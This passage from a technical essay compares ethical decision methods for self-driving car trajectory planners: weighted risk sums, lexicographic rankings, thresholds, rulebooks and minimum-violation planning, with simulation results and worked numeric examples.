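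The responsibility term brings the problem back. Geisslinger keeps r below 1 so that raising a responsible person's risk can never improve the planner's score, but this guarantee covers only the total-risk term. Under the survey weights, if the responsible person is also the safer of two people, an r above about 0.55 makes the equality term outweigh the total-risk term, and raising that person's risk does improve the score. A designer can prevent both faults by discarding every Pareto-dominated trajectory before scoring the rest.

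Dividing by the number of road users keeps the total-risk term on the same scale in every scene, as intended, but it also gives each person's risk less weight when there are more road users. Reducing one pedestrian's risk by 0.01 lowers the term by 0.005 if there are two road users and by only 0.0005 if there are twenty. The penalty for a delay stays the same, so on a crowded street the planner will accept more risk to each person to save the same amount of time, as long as the trajectory stays within R_max.

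### The 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for comparing planners. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others are dangerous situations that researchers built by hand. The comparison included a "selfish" planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard planner that has no risk term. In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and ran each of the three principles alone. The table gives the total harm from the simulated crashes, where 1 corresponds to one certain serious injury. The column for people in other vehicles is his figure for everyone outside the car minus his figure for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

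| Planner | In the car | Vulnerable road users | In other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

In these results, considering risk at all nearly halves the harm. Even the selfish planner does far less harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the standard one, because avoiding a collision usually protects people both inside and outside the car.

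Geisslinger correctly concludes that his planner shifts harm from vulnerable road users to the car, but he omits the larger increase in harm to people in other vehicles. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduces harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91 and increases harm by 0.51 in the car and by 1.07 in other vehicles. People in other vehicles are neither the most vulnerable nor the ones who chose to ride in a self-driving car.

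These figures also make the case for combining principles look weak. Minimising total risk alone does less harm overall than the combination does, and almost as little to vulnerable road users. Equality alone protects vulnerable road users best but leaves the car's occupants much worse off. The worst-off principle, which ignores probability, does nearly as much harm as having no risk term.

The differences between the better planners may not be reliable, because they come from a small number of crashes. The preprint's results, with equal weights, were also less favourable, with harm to people outside the car about the same under the selfish planner as under the combined one. The totals are also weak evidence about the rate of injuries in real traffic, because many of the scenarios are unusually hard. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36% in one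 phase and 50% in the other.

Limiting the maximum risk had a larger effect than choosing between selfish and combined planning. When Geisslinger added an R_max of one in 1,000 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 14.13. It fell further to 13.32 at one in 10,000 and 12.00 at one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 at one in a million. He attributes the rise to the simulation, in which slowing or stopping can cause crashes because the other road users follow fixed paths and never react. A slow vehicle may drive into the back of the car.

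The fixed paths also made it impossible to test the responsibility term, because if nobody else can avoid a collision, only the car can be responsible for avoiding it. Geisslinger left comfort out of the tests too, and assumed that the car followed every planned trajectory exactly. TUM (2023), the university where he developed the planner, announced that it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR, but all the results above come from simulation.

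The planner would need to be faster before such a test. On one core of a laptop processor, the standard planner took about 1.1 milliseconds for each trajectory, and the risk and responsibility calculations added 1.6, so it could assess only about 37 trajectories in the tenth of a second between plans. The prototype is in Python and its author did not optimise it for speed, so a production version could be much faster. Most of the extra time goes into estimating risk, including 37% for collision probabilities and 25% for harm. Calculating the ethical cost from those estimates takes about 0.1% of the extra time.

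Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a similar risk cost, combining collision probability with harm, to train a neural network on recorded traffic. The designer sets a limit on the risk the car may accumulate, and the training raises the weight on risk while the car exceeds the limit and lowers it while the car is within it. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training replays them more often than ordinary ones. As predictions for pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the paths that people actually took, with some random noise, which is better information than a real car ever has. The limit applies to a single combined figure, so it balances risk against driving performance but doesn't determine how to balance a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's.

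### Egoistic, altruistic and collective planning

In the worked case, changing w shifts the score between counting only the pedestrian's risk and counting only the passenger's. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested something similar on a larger scale. Besides the two planners described earlier, which they call egoistic and collective, they ran an altruistic planner that minimises only the risk as other road users would see it. The 683 scenarios consisted of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded scenes from a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, at different levels of uncertainty about how well other people could predict the car.

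At one T-junction where the car had to turn left, it turned before another vehicle arrived under the egoistic planner, but stopped to let the vehicle pass under the other two. Collective planning lowered the risk to others, as described earlier, while adding a little risk for the car and delaying it very little. At the T-junctions, the car travelled about 52 metres on average under both the collective and egoistic planners.

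Altruistic planning had the worst total. It put much more risk on the car without consistently making others safer than collective planning did. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car came within 3.6 to 4.0 metres of the nearest road user on average, slightly closer than the egoistic car at 4.1 metres. Ignoring the passenger therefore doesn't reliably protect everyone else, at least where most of the danger comes from collisions that threaten both the passenger and other road users.

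These results would not carry over to a choice between a passenger and a pedestrian. The severity model depended on the vehicles' speeds and which parts collided, and did not represent how much more easily a car injures someone who isn't protected by a vehicle. The simulations mainly show the effect of accounting for other people's uncertainty about the car. They also covered only the two extremes and an equal average, so they don't show how the results change between those points.

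### Critics of the combined planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) commented on the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics in the debate that followed the planner's publication argued that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

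Geisslinger agrees that they can oppose each other, and gives three examples in which one principle alone makes a strange choice.

- Minimising total risk favours a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of harm of 0.6 to each of two people.
- Equality favours certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of harm of 0.1 to one of them.
- Protecting the worst-off favours certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to another over a 50% chance of maximal harm to each.

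He argues for combining the principles because, in each example, the other two count against the strange choice. This is a reasonable argument for using several principles, since the planner would need only one if they never conflicted. In the simulations they sometimes led to very different driving, and in a few scenarios the trajectories chosen under different principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. But the argument doesn't justify any particular weights, and the levelling-down example shows that a combination can also lead to a bad choice.

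The complaint about context is harder to answer, particularly for the worst-off term, which Geisslinger takes from John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over their whole lives, whereas the person worst off in a crash may have been very fortunate until then. Rawls also defended choosing by the worst outcome when people have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities. A planner has estimates of the probabilities, but the worst-off term does not use them. Applying the principle to each person's risk instead of to harm alone, as minimax does, would remove this part of the problem. Geisslinger himself mentions the criticism that the principle gives undue weight to the claims of the worst-off.

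### Many small risks against one large risk

Another, older objection to adding up risks is that many small benefits can outweigh a grave danger to one person. In a 2021 forerunner of the planner paper, Geisslinger et al. identified weighing human lives against each other as the main problem that carries over from trolley cases to self-driving cars.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving bus with 40 standing passengers. Braking hard keeps the pedestrian safe but gives each passenger a 0.01 risk of serious injury from a fall. Braking gently keeps the passengers safe but gives the pedestrian a 0.30 risk of serious injury. With equal weights, the risks add up to 0.40 for braking hard and 0.30 for braking gently, so the bus brakes gently. Under a minimax rule, which minimises the highest risk to any one person, the bus brakes hard because 0.01 is lower than 0.30.

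A critic of adding risks can argue that no passenger has nearly as strong a complaint as the pedestrian. The passengers' 40 small risks add up to 0.40, but no single person bears a risk that high. Rawls objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds, arguing that it ignores the distinction between persons by treating a society's gains and losses as if one individual had them all. A defender can reply that in 100 such emergencies, hard braking would seriously injure about 40 passengers, while gentle braking would seriously injure about 30 pedestrians. Each injured passenger is hurt as badly as an injured pedestrian, and it would be odd to count the passengers' injuries for less because the risk was spread across many people beforehand.

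This reply seems strong when the small risks are risks of the same injury, but it does not work when the small benefits are of a different kind, such as a few seconds saved. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner makes such trade-offs because it adds mobility and comfort to the cost of every valid trajectory. Suppose a fleet saves five seconds on each of ten million passes by driving closer to pedestrians, and each pass adds a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury. The fleet would save about 14,000 hours and seriously injure about ten people. An R_max of one in 100,000 would allow every pass, since the limit applies to each manoeuvre separately.

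Geisslinger and colleagues point out that societies already make such trade-offs, for example when they set speed limits that balance risk against traffic flow. One could add that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a policy with a small total risk and a large total benefit may be good for nearly everyone in the long run. This argument is weaker for people who walk everywhere.

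The German ethics commission tried to reconcile minimising harm with its ban on counting lives against each other. According to Geisslinger, the commission held that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent. He thinks his planner meets this condition, but his results don't really support him. Compared with the standard planner, it reduced harm unequally, by 81% for vulnerable road users, 51% for people in other vehicles and 23% for people in the car. Compared with the selfish planner, two of the three groups suffered more harm, so whether his planner sacrifices anyone depends on which planner it would replace.

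A designer who finds both adding and minimax too extreme could square each person's risk before adding, so that large risks count disproportionately more. In the bus example, hard braking scores 40 × 0.0001 = 0.004 and gentle braking scores 0.09, so the bus brakes hard. With thousands of passengers, their total could still outweigh the pedestrian's risk. In the worked case, braking scores 0.090, the swerve 0.040 and the partial swerve 0.037, so the partial swerve is narrowly preferred. Unlike the equality term, squaring never improves a plan's score for making someone less safe. However, it counts a risk as smaller when it is split across several exposures. Exposing a cyclist to a risk of 0.01 twice scores 0.0002, while exposing them once to a risk of 0.02 scores 0.0004, although the chance of injury is almost the same.

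## Ranking duties in order of priority

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on any other, so saving enough time can outweigh a danger to a pedestrian. A designer who objects to this can rank the goals instead of weighting them. Lexicographic ordering compares options on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, as in alphabetical sorting. The designer has to decide which duty comes first, but not how much more it matters. A question about order is also easier to put to a regulator or the public than one about weights.

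In the worked case, ranking the pedestrian first leads to the swerve, which has the lowest risk for the pedestrian (0.02). Ranking the passenger first leads to braking, which has the lowest risk for the passenger (0.01). The partial swerve is second best for both, so it is not chosen under either order.

### Tiny differences that decide everything

Suppose the car has a fourth option, a sharper swerve through a gap in the wall and into a river. This option gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.019 and the passenger a risk of 0.90. A planner that puts the pedestrian first would choose it over the ordinary swerve. In 1,000 such emergencies, that choice would spare one pedestrian and seriously injure 700 more passengers.

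The passenger's risk has no influence here because it only breaks ties, and two pedestrian risks calculated to several decimal places are almost never equal. In practice, only the pedestrian's risk affects the choice. A difference of 0.001 is also far smaller than the likely error in the estimates. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which costs of 3.005 and 100 rank ahead of costs of 3.006 and 2.

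A weighted sum would choose the river only if the pedestrian's risk counted more than 700 times as much as the passenger's. Even a weight that large wouldn't produce a strict ranking, since the pedestrian's risk could differ by less than 0.001 between another pair of options. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that a finite weighted sum generally permits trade-offs between priority levels, however large the weights. A strict ranking is therefore a more extreme position than giving the pedestrian's risk a very large weight.

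A strict ranking is easier to defend between goals of different kinds, such as avoiding collisions and keeping passengers comfortable. Even then, following it literally goes too far, because every metre of driving carries some risk of a collision, and a car that put minimising that risk above making progress would never move.

### Accepting risks below a limit

The usual repair is a threshold, a level of risk at or below which all options count as equally acceptable. Wongpiromsarn defines the violation of a rule as the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold:

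violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 0.15 for the pedestrian, the swerve, the partial swerve and the river all have a violation of zero, while braking has a violation of 0.15. The car then compares the passenger's risk in the three options with no violation. It makes the partial swerve, where that risk is lowest at 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the swerve. This method can therefore choose a compromise that no weighted sum of the two risks would choose.

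The table shows what the car does at different thresholds for whichever person comes first. The other person's risk has no threshold.

| Threshold for the person ranked first | Pedestrian first | Passenger first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerve | Brake |
| 0.10 | Swerve | Brake |
| 0.15 | Partial swerve | Partial swerve |
| 0.20 | Partial swerve | Swerve |
| 0.30 | Brake | Swerve |

At a risk threshold of 0.15, it makes no difference whether the passenger or the pedestrian is ranked first. At 0.30, the results are the reverse of what the ranking suggests. A planner that ranks the pedestrian first selects braking, the most dangerous of the three manoeuvres for the pedestrian. All three are acceptable for the pedestrian at that threshold, so the choice depends on the passenger's risk. A manufacturer could therefore announce that its cars put pedestrians first, yet set a high threshold that protects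 passengers in nearly every conflict, so an assessor needs to see the thresholds as well as the ranking.

Above the threshold, even a small difference in the pedestrian's risk still decides the choice. If the pedestrian's threshold were 0.01, swerving would exceed it by 0.01 and driving into the river by 0.009, so the car would again drive into the river. A threshold suited to everyday driving, such as one in ten million, would have the same problem in an emergency, when the risk from every option is far above it. The designer could add a higher-ranked rule that nobody's risk may exceed 0.50, which would exclude the river at any pedestrian threshold.

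Below the threshold, reducing the risk further has no value. If the threshold is one in a million and the next rule is about travel time, the planner won't add even a tenth of a second to the trip to cut a pedestrian's risk from nine in ten million to almost nothing. A weighted sum would give the reduction some value. One solution is to include the pedestrian's risk again at a lower rank, without a threshold, in a weighted sum with travel time. This brings back the weights, but only for choices among risks the designer already accepts.

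### Why tolerances can go round in circles

A designer might instead ignore small differences in the pedestrian's risk. For example, the planner could compare two options on the pedestrian's risk if those risks differ by more than 0.05, and on the passenger's risk otherwise. This seems more natural than a fixed threshold and would also reject the river, but it can produce a cycle.

| Option | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Loses to |
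|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| B | 0.14 | 0.20 | C |
| C | 0.18 | 0.10 | A |

A and B differ by only 0.04 for the pedestrian, which is within the tolerance, so B wins because it is safer for the passenger. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.08, more than the tolerance, so A wins because it is safer for the pedestrian. Every option loses to another, so there is no best one.

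Software that compared the options in turn would still return an answer, but it would depend on the order of comparison. Comparing A with B and then the winner with C gives C. Starting with B and C gives A, and starting with A and C gives B. A car that replans several times a second might switch between manoeuvres only because the order of the options had changed.

Thresholds avoid this because each option's violation is a number that doesn't depend on the other options. With a pedestrian threshold of 0.15, the violation is zero for A and B and 0.03 for C, so B is best. Wongpiromsarn proves in general that such comparisons form a preorder, so if one trajectory is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

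Another way to avoid cycles is to keep only the options whose risk to the pedestrian is within 0.05 of the lowest available. This keeps A and B, and the car chooses B. But if a lorry then blocks A, the lowest remaining risk is 0.14, so C comes within the tolerance and the car switches to C. It changes its plan because it has lost an option it wasn't going to take, which would be hard to justify after a crash.

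### Rulebooks

A complete ranking also requires the designer to order every pair of duties, including pairs that nobody has thought about. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Their method uses a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The company nuTonomy used this method on its self-driving cars.

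Each rule is a function that scores an outcome zero if it complies, and higher the more badly it breaks the rule. A rule that recorded only whether the car ever exceeded 45 km/h would give the car no reason to slow down once it had. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car stays above the limit, or both how long and by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

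One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. This resembles the priority lists of van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, except that rules can be broken to different degrees. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, the result is lexicographic ordering.

Censi and colleagues illustrate an incomplete ranking with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave a proper gap, taking either a shorter or a longer path. The top rule is to avoid ending up blocked. The next two rules, staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, aren't ranked against each other, and keeping the path short comes last. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and the shorter path across the boundary is better than the longer one,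 but squeezing past and crossing the boundary remain unranked. If the designer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, while the opposite ranking makes it take the shorter path across the boundary.

A designer can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already expresses:

- Rank two rules that had no ranking between them.
- Merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance with a weighted sum.
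- Add a new rule below all the others.

This lets developers start from an international rulebook and add local rules for each country. Adding a rule anywhere except the bottom can reverse earlier preferences, so adding a safety requirement late would mean checking the whole rulebook again.

Censi and colleagues hope that national regulations, based on public debate, will set the main priorities, and that developers will fill in the rest. This works well for lane markings and path lengths. In the worked case, though, if the rulebook left the two people's safety unranked, none of the three manoeuvres would be better than another, which is the result Pareto optimality already gave. The regulator would have left the hardest question, how to rank the two people's safety, to the developer.

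A rulebook can also rank things that have little to do with safety. In another of their examples, the car can hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. That may well be the right choice, since it spares the people in the oncoming vehicle. But suppose that in the worked case a court would blame the pedestrian for stepping out and the car for hitting the wall. Under the same rulebook, the car would brake to avoid a collision that would be its own fault, leaving the pedestrian with a risk of 0.30. Fault may be relevant to who should bear a risk, but this ranking puts it above any difference in the number or severity of injuries.

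### Four ways past a group of pedestrians

The original rulebooks compare outcomes after the event, when everyone's movements are known, but a planner has to choose while pedestrians' future movements are uncertain. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The measures can differ, so a designer might use the worst case for collisions and the expected value for comfort.

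In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, and a group of pedestrians is walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There are four possibilities:

- With a probability of 0.98, nobody enters the road whatever the car does.
- With a probability of 0.001, somebody enters it whatever the car does.
- With a probability of 0.009, somebody crosses if the car slows down at all, taking this as an invitation.
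- With a probability of 0.01, somebody crosses only if the car slows by more than 3 m/s².

The car can keep its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s², or keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and violations are measured by the square of the impact speed. The next rule is to stay in the lane, and violations are measured by how many metres the car moves out of it. Below that are traffic flow and comfort, which the rulebook doesn't rank against each other. Violations of traffic flow are measured by how far the car's speed falls below the limit, and violations of comfort by the square of any braking beyond 1 m/s².

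| Trajectory | Chance that somebody enters the road | Collision violation if they do | Expected collision violation | Lane | Flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 0.010 | 175 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has an expected collision violation nearly eight times that of keeping speed. Braking at 1 m/s² over 25 metres reduces the square of the speed only from 225 to 175, so the car would still hit a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s instead of 15, and somebody is ten times as likely to enter the road when the car slows. The probabilities are invented, and a real pedestrian who saw a car slowing might also have more time to step back. But the example shows that braking gently can be worse than either keeping speed or braking hard.

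The best trajectory depends on the risk measure and on two thresholds. In the next table, the flow and comfort rules have thresholds of zero.

| Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Best if the lane threshold is 0 | Best if the lane threshold is 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | Brake to a stop | Move over |
| Expected value | 0.3 | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |
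| Value at risk, level 0.99 | 0 | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |
| Worst case | 0 | Brake to a stop | Move over |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow gently | Move over |

Under value at risk at level 0.99, keeping speed counts as harmless because the chance of a collision is only one in a thousand. With a lane threshold of zero and a strict collision rule, the car makes an emergency stop beside people on a pavement to avoid leaving its lane by a metre. This repeats the river problem at a lower rank, since a small departure from the lane outweighs any amount of delay and discomfort. Allowing the car to leave its lane by a metre fixes this, provided nobody is in the next lane. The example leaves out oncoming traffic, although it was inspired by a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving round a person who had fallen into the road.

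Slowing gently ranks first only if the designer ignores how likely a collision is and accepts one at 13.2 m/s but not at 15 m/s. Hardly anyone would choose those settings. Wongpiromsarn adds that slowing gently can also rank first under conditional value at risk if the level is above about 0.9987, but this too requires a collision threshold of at least 175. With a threshold of zero, braking to a stop would still rank higher.

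Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every setting, and that the method's advantage is being able to explain each choice. If the chosen trajectory does worse than an alternative on one rule, it must do better on another rule that isn't of lower priority, in at least one situation that could occur. An assessor can look up that rule and that situation. This helps to trace a decision but only weakly justifies it. If the car slows gently, the situation that explains the choice is one where somebody enters the road whatever the car does, which has a probability of 0.001. The explanation would be correct even though slowing gently is much more dangerous overall.

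### Hard constraints and costs

Planning software can enforce a rule as a hard constraint, which removes every trajectory that breaks the rule, or as a penalty, which makes those trajectories score worse. Nothing can outweigh a hard constraint, but a planner with several of them may have no trajectories left. In the worked case, limiting both people's risk to 0.10 removes all three manoeuvres. Penalties always leave the planner with a best trajectory, but they need weights. Censi and colleagues reject the idea that a situation can have no acceptable answer, because a car facing only catastrophic outcomes must still choose the least bad one.

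*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. The car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking and steering rate, are always hard constraints. The driving rules also start as hard constraints, but if the software can't satisfy them all, it turns them into penalties to minimise, in order of priority.

The software first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-priority group of rules and adds a penalty for breaking them. If that fails, it relaxes the next group alone, then both groups together, and so on. It relaxes the highest-priority group only when every combination of the others has failed. In the worked case, with limits of 0.10 and the pedestrian ranked higher, it would relax the passenger's limit and choose the swerve.

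Three groups give eight combinations to try, and ten give 1,024. Xiao and colleagues report that each optimisation problem usually takes less than 0.01 seconds to solve, but the software solves one for every time step of the trajectory. A trajectory with 50 steps could take up to half a second for each combination. That is fast enough for checking trajectories after a drive, but too slow for an emergency unless the computer tries many combinations at once.

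### Searching for the best trajectory

If the planner has already generated a few hundred trajectories and estimated their risks, as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does, ranking is easy because the software only has to sort a list. Ranking becomes difficult when the planner searches a continuous range of steering and speed for the best trajectory.

The standard method optimises the rules one at a time. It finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, makes that value a constraint, and then optimises the next rule. Researchers have used such rankings in model predictive control, in which the software plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Penlington and colleagues cite an early example, the "ethical decision-making platform" of Wang and colleagues (2020), which uses a lexicographic predictive controller.

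Optimising the rules one at a time, in order of priority, can leave the car stuck with a poor plan, because the software ignores the lower-ranked rules at each step. Penlington and colleagues tested this with a traffic jam ahead of the car and another vehicle cutting in. The car could stop behind the jam or move into a free lane, and both options satisfied the three highest-ranked rules. The fourth rule was to arrive on time, so changing lanes was better. In all 15 variants of the scenario, the car stayed behind the jam when it used the rule-by-rule method.

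Their own method, Lexicographic Descent, combines all the rules in a single weighted sum and gradually reduces the relative weight of the lower-priority ones as it searches. It changed lanes in 14 variants and gave the better result in 13. In one of the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the second, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder. Most of the difference in average violations of the top rule, on collisions and clearance, must come from those two cases (0.0038 for Lexicographic Descent against 0.00006 for the rule-by-rule method). The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. The rule-by-rule method had higher average violations of every rule, and in two scenarios it left the road and stopped.

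Lexicographic Descent reaches a strict ranking only if the search runs forever. With the settings in the driving tests, each rule had only about 2.2 times the weight of the next one after all 480 steps. The results therefore came from a weighted sum with moderate weights, not from a strict ranking. This may be an advantage, since weights like these would never send the passenger into the river for a gain of 0.001 on a higher-ranked rule. But a developer who used the method couldn't promise a regulator that comfort never counts against safety.

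### Breaking the rules as little as possible

Halder and colleagues also use a single score, but theirs preserves the ranking exactly. Their method is a form of minimum-violation planning. When no trajectory can satisfy every requirement, it looks for the one that breaks them least, in order of priority. They state the requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions over time such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually make progress". The logic also provides a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks each requirement.

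To stop tiny differences from deciding the choice, they divide each violation into intervals and treat all values in the same interval as equal. In one example, the collision rule has a score of 0 or 1, progress a score from 0 to 6, and lane keeping a score from 0 to 3. The total is:

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping

The worst possible scores for progress and lane keeping add up to 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. The worst lane-keeping score is 3, so it can never outweigh one step of progress. A weighted sum can reproduce a ranking here because each rule has only a few possible scores.

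The width of the intervals matters as much as the ranking. Suppose the designer puts the pedestrian first in the worked case and divides both people's risks into intervals of 0.10. The swerve is then chosen because it is the only one of the three original manoeuvres in the pedestrian's lowest interval. With intervals of 0.15, the partial swerve is also in the pedestrian's lowest interval, and it is chosen because it is in a lower interval for the passenger than the swerve. The river is not chosen at either width because it is in a much higher interval for the passenger. Unlike a single threshold, intervals also prevent tiny differences from deciding between two high risks, unless the risks fall on either side of a boundary.

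In 10,000 artificial problems, Halder and colleagues found that using more intervals brought the results closer to those of a strict ranking. They present this as a success, which it is if the strict ranking is the goal. But very narrow intervals also bring back the sensitivity that the intervals were meant to remove, so a designer shouldn't just use as many as the computer can handle.

They then tested the planner on 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios with 12 ranked rules, including avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances, keeping a safe distance and staying on schedule. The planner took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a trajectory. Optimising the rules one at a time with the same search software took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods worked, the trajectories were almost equally good. The high failure rate may be partly due to the search software,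 which samples trajectories at random and had to discard any that did worse on a higher-priority rule.

In one scenario, the car moved to the right to let an ambulance pass, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. This behaviour is sensible, but a planning time of 0.38 seconds is too long for a planner that was supposed to update its plan every 0.2 seconds, even though the tests ran on a powerful workstation processor. Halder and colleagues also recommend that a remote operator or an automated checking system approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule. In an emergency like the worked case, only an automated system could respond in time.

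The collision rule in these tests recorded only whether the car hit something. If the wall and the traffic island counted as obstacles, and all three manoeuvres in the worked case were certain to cause a collision, they would score equally under this rule. Lower-ranked rules, such as keeping a distance or staying in the lane, would then determine whether the car hit the pedestrian. The method allows finer measures of a collision, which a planner would need if it had to choose between people.

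### Ranking with a guaranteed margin of error

None of these search methods guarantees how close the plan it finds in the time available is to the best one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a method that does, under certain assumptions. It uses branch and bound, which divides the possible plans into regions and discards those that can't contain the best plan.

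The method assumes a limit on how quickly the risk can change as the plan changes. Suppose the plan at the centre of a region has a risk of 0.20, and the risk of any other plan in the region can differ from that by at most 0.05. Every plan in the region then has a risk of at least 0.15. If the software has found a plan elsewhere with a risk of 0.12, and the threshold is below 0.12, it can discard the whole region. Otherwise it splits the region in two and checks each half. When time runs out, it returns the best plan found so far and the largest amount by which that plan could fall short on each rule. The method doesn't need to find the exact optimum for one rule before moving on to the next.

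The test was a simulated merge between two vehicles on a motorway. The rules, in order, were to avoid a collision, not to make the vehicle behind brake too hard, to keep a three-second gap to both vehicles, and to drive comfortably. The starting plan ignored the other vehicles and exceeded the threshold for the rear vehicle's braking by 0.28 m/s². The final plan met the thresholds for the first three rules and was more comfortable. However, the gap rule allowed a shortfall of two seconds, so the car could merge with a gap of about one second in the worst tenth of cases and still comply.

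The software had 50 milliseconds to make each plan, enough to plan 20 times a second. It took 50.3 milliseconds on average and found its final plan within 22. But these times exclude estimating the risks, which is usually the slow part. The software used about 370 risk estimates, most of which required simulating the merge with 200 different versions of the other drivers' behaviour. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network would usually replace these simulations, and that the guarantee doesn't yet cover the network's errors.

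The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on how quickly the risk can change between plans. For the merging test, Wongpiromsarn estimated this limit from a random sample of pairs of plans, then raised the estimate to be safe. If the risk changes faster between some other pair, the software could discard the region that contains the best plan and still report a small margin of error.

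## Adjusting priorities to the situation

The weights and rankings described so far stay the same wherever the car is. Many designers would prefer dynamic prioritisation, in which the car gives pedestrians more weight outside a school than beside a motorway, or less weight if they cross against a red light. People call such a car context-sensitive, but they also use the term for a car that applies the same weights to new facts. An assessor needs to distinguish the two, because a response to new facts must be justified with evidence about injuries, but changing the weights requires a moral argument.

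### Changed facts and changed weights

Suppose a lorry is approaching in the oncoming lane in the worked case, which raises the passenger's risk in a full swerve from 0.20 to 0.60. With equal weights, the car now makes the partial swerve, because the full swerve has become more dangerous, not because anyone's safety has become more or less important. With the lorry there, the partial swerve has the best score whenever the passenger's share of the weight is between about 0.20 and 0.57, whereas no weights could select it in the original case.

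Now suppose there is no lorry, but the pedestrian crossed against a red light, and the designer has programmed the planner to count only half the risk to anyone who does this. The car brakes in its lane because the pedestrian's risk now adds less to the total, although each manoeuvre is as likely to injure each person as before.

| Situation | Brake | Swerve | Partial swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
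| Original case | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.27 | Swerve |
| Lorry, no discount | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.27 | Partial swerve |
| No lorry, pedestrian's risk halved | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | Brake |
| Lorry, pedestrian's risk halved | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.20 | Brake |

If d is the discount and there is no lorry, braking and swerving score equally when 0.30(1 − d) + 0.01 = 0.02(1 − d) + 0.20. The car therefore switches from swerving to braking at a discount of about 0.32. In 100 such emergencies, a fleet with a slightly smaller discount would seriously injure about 2 pedestrians and 20 passengers, while a fleet with a slightly larger one would seriously injure about 30 pedestrians and 1 passenger. With the lorry there, a discount of 0.25 is enough to switch the car from the partial swerve to braking.

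In software, the distinction is artificial because any rule for changing the weights is equivalent to a fixed formula with an extra input, such as the colour of the light, but the designer still has to defend the discount on moral grounds. The same input can affect both the estimated risks and the weights. If people who cross against a red light are less likely to look up and jump back, the planner should raise its estimate of their risk, but a discount would then lower the weighted figure. An assessor who saw only the result could not tell the two adjustments apart, so the planner should record the estimated risks and the weights separately.

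### Discounting the risk of people who caused the danger

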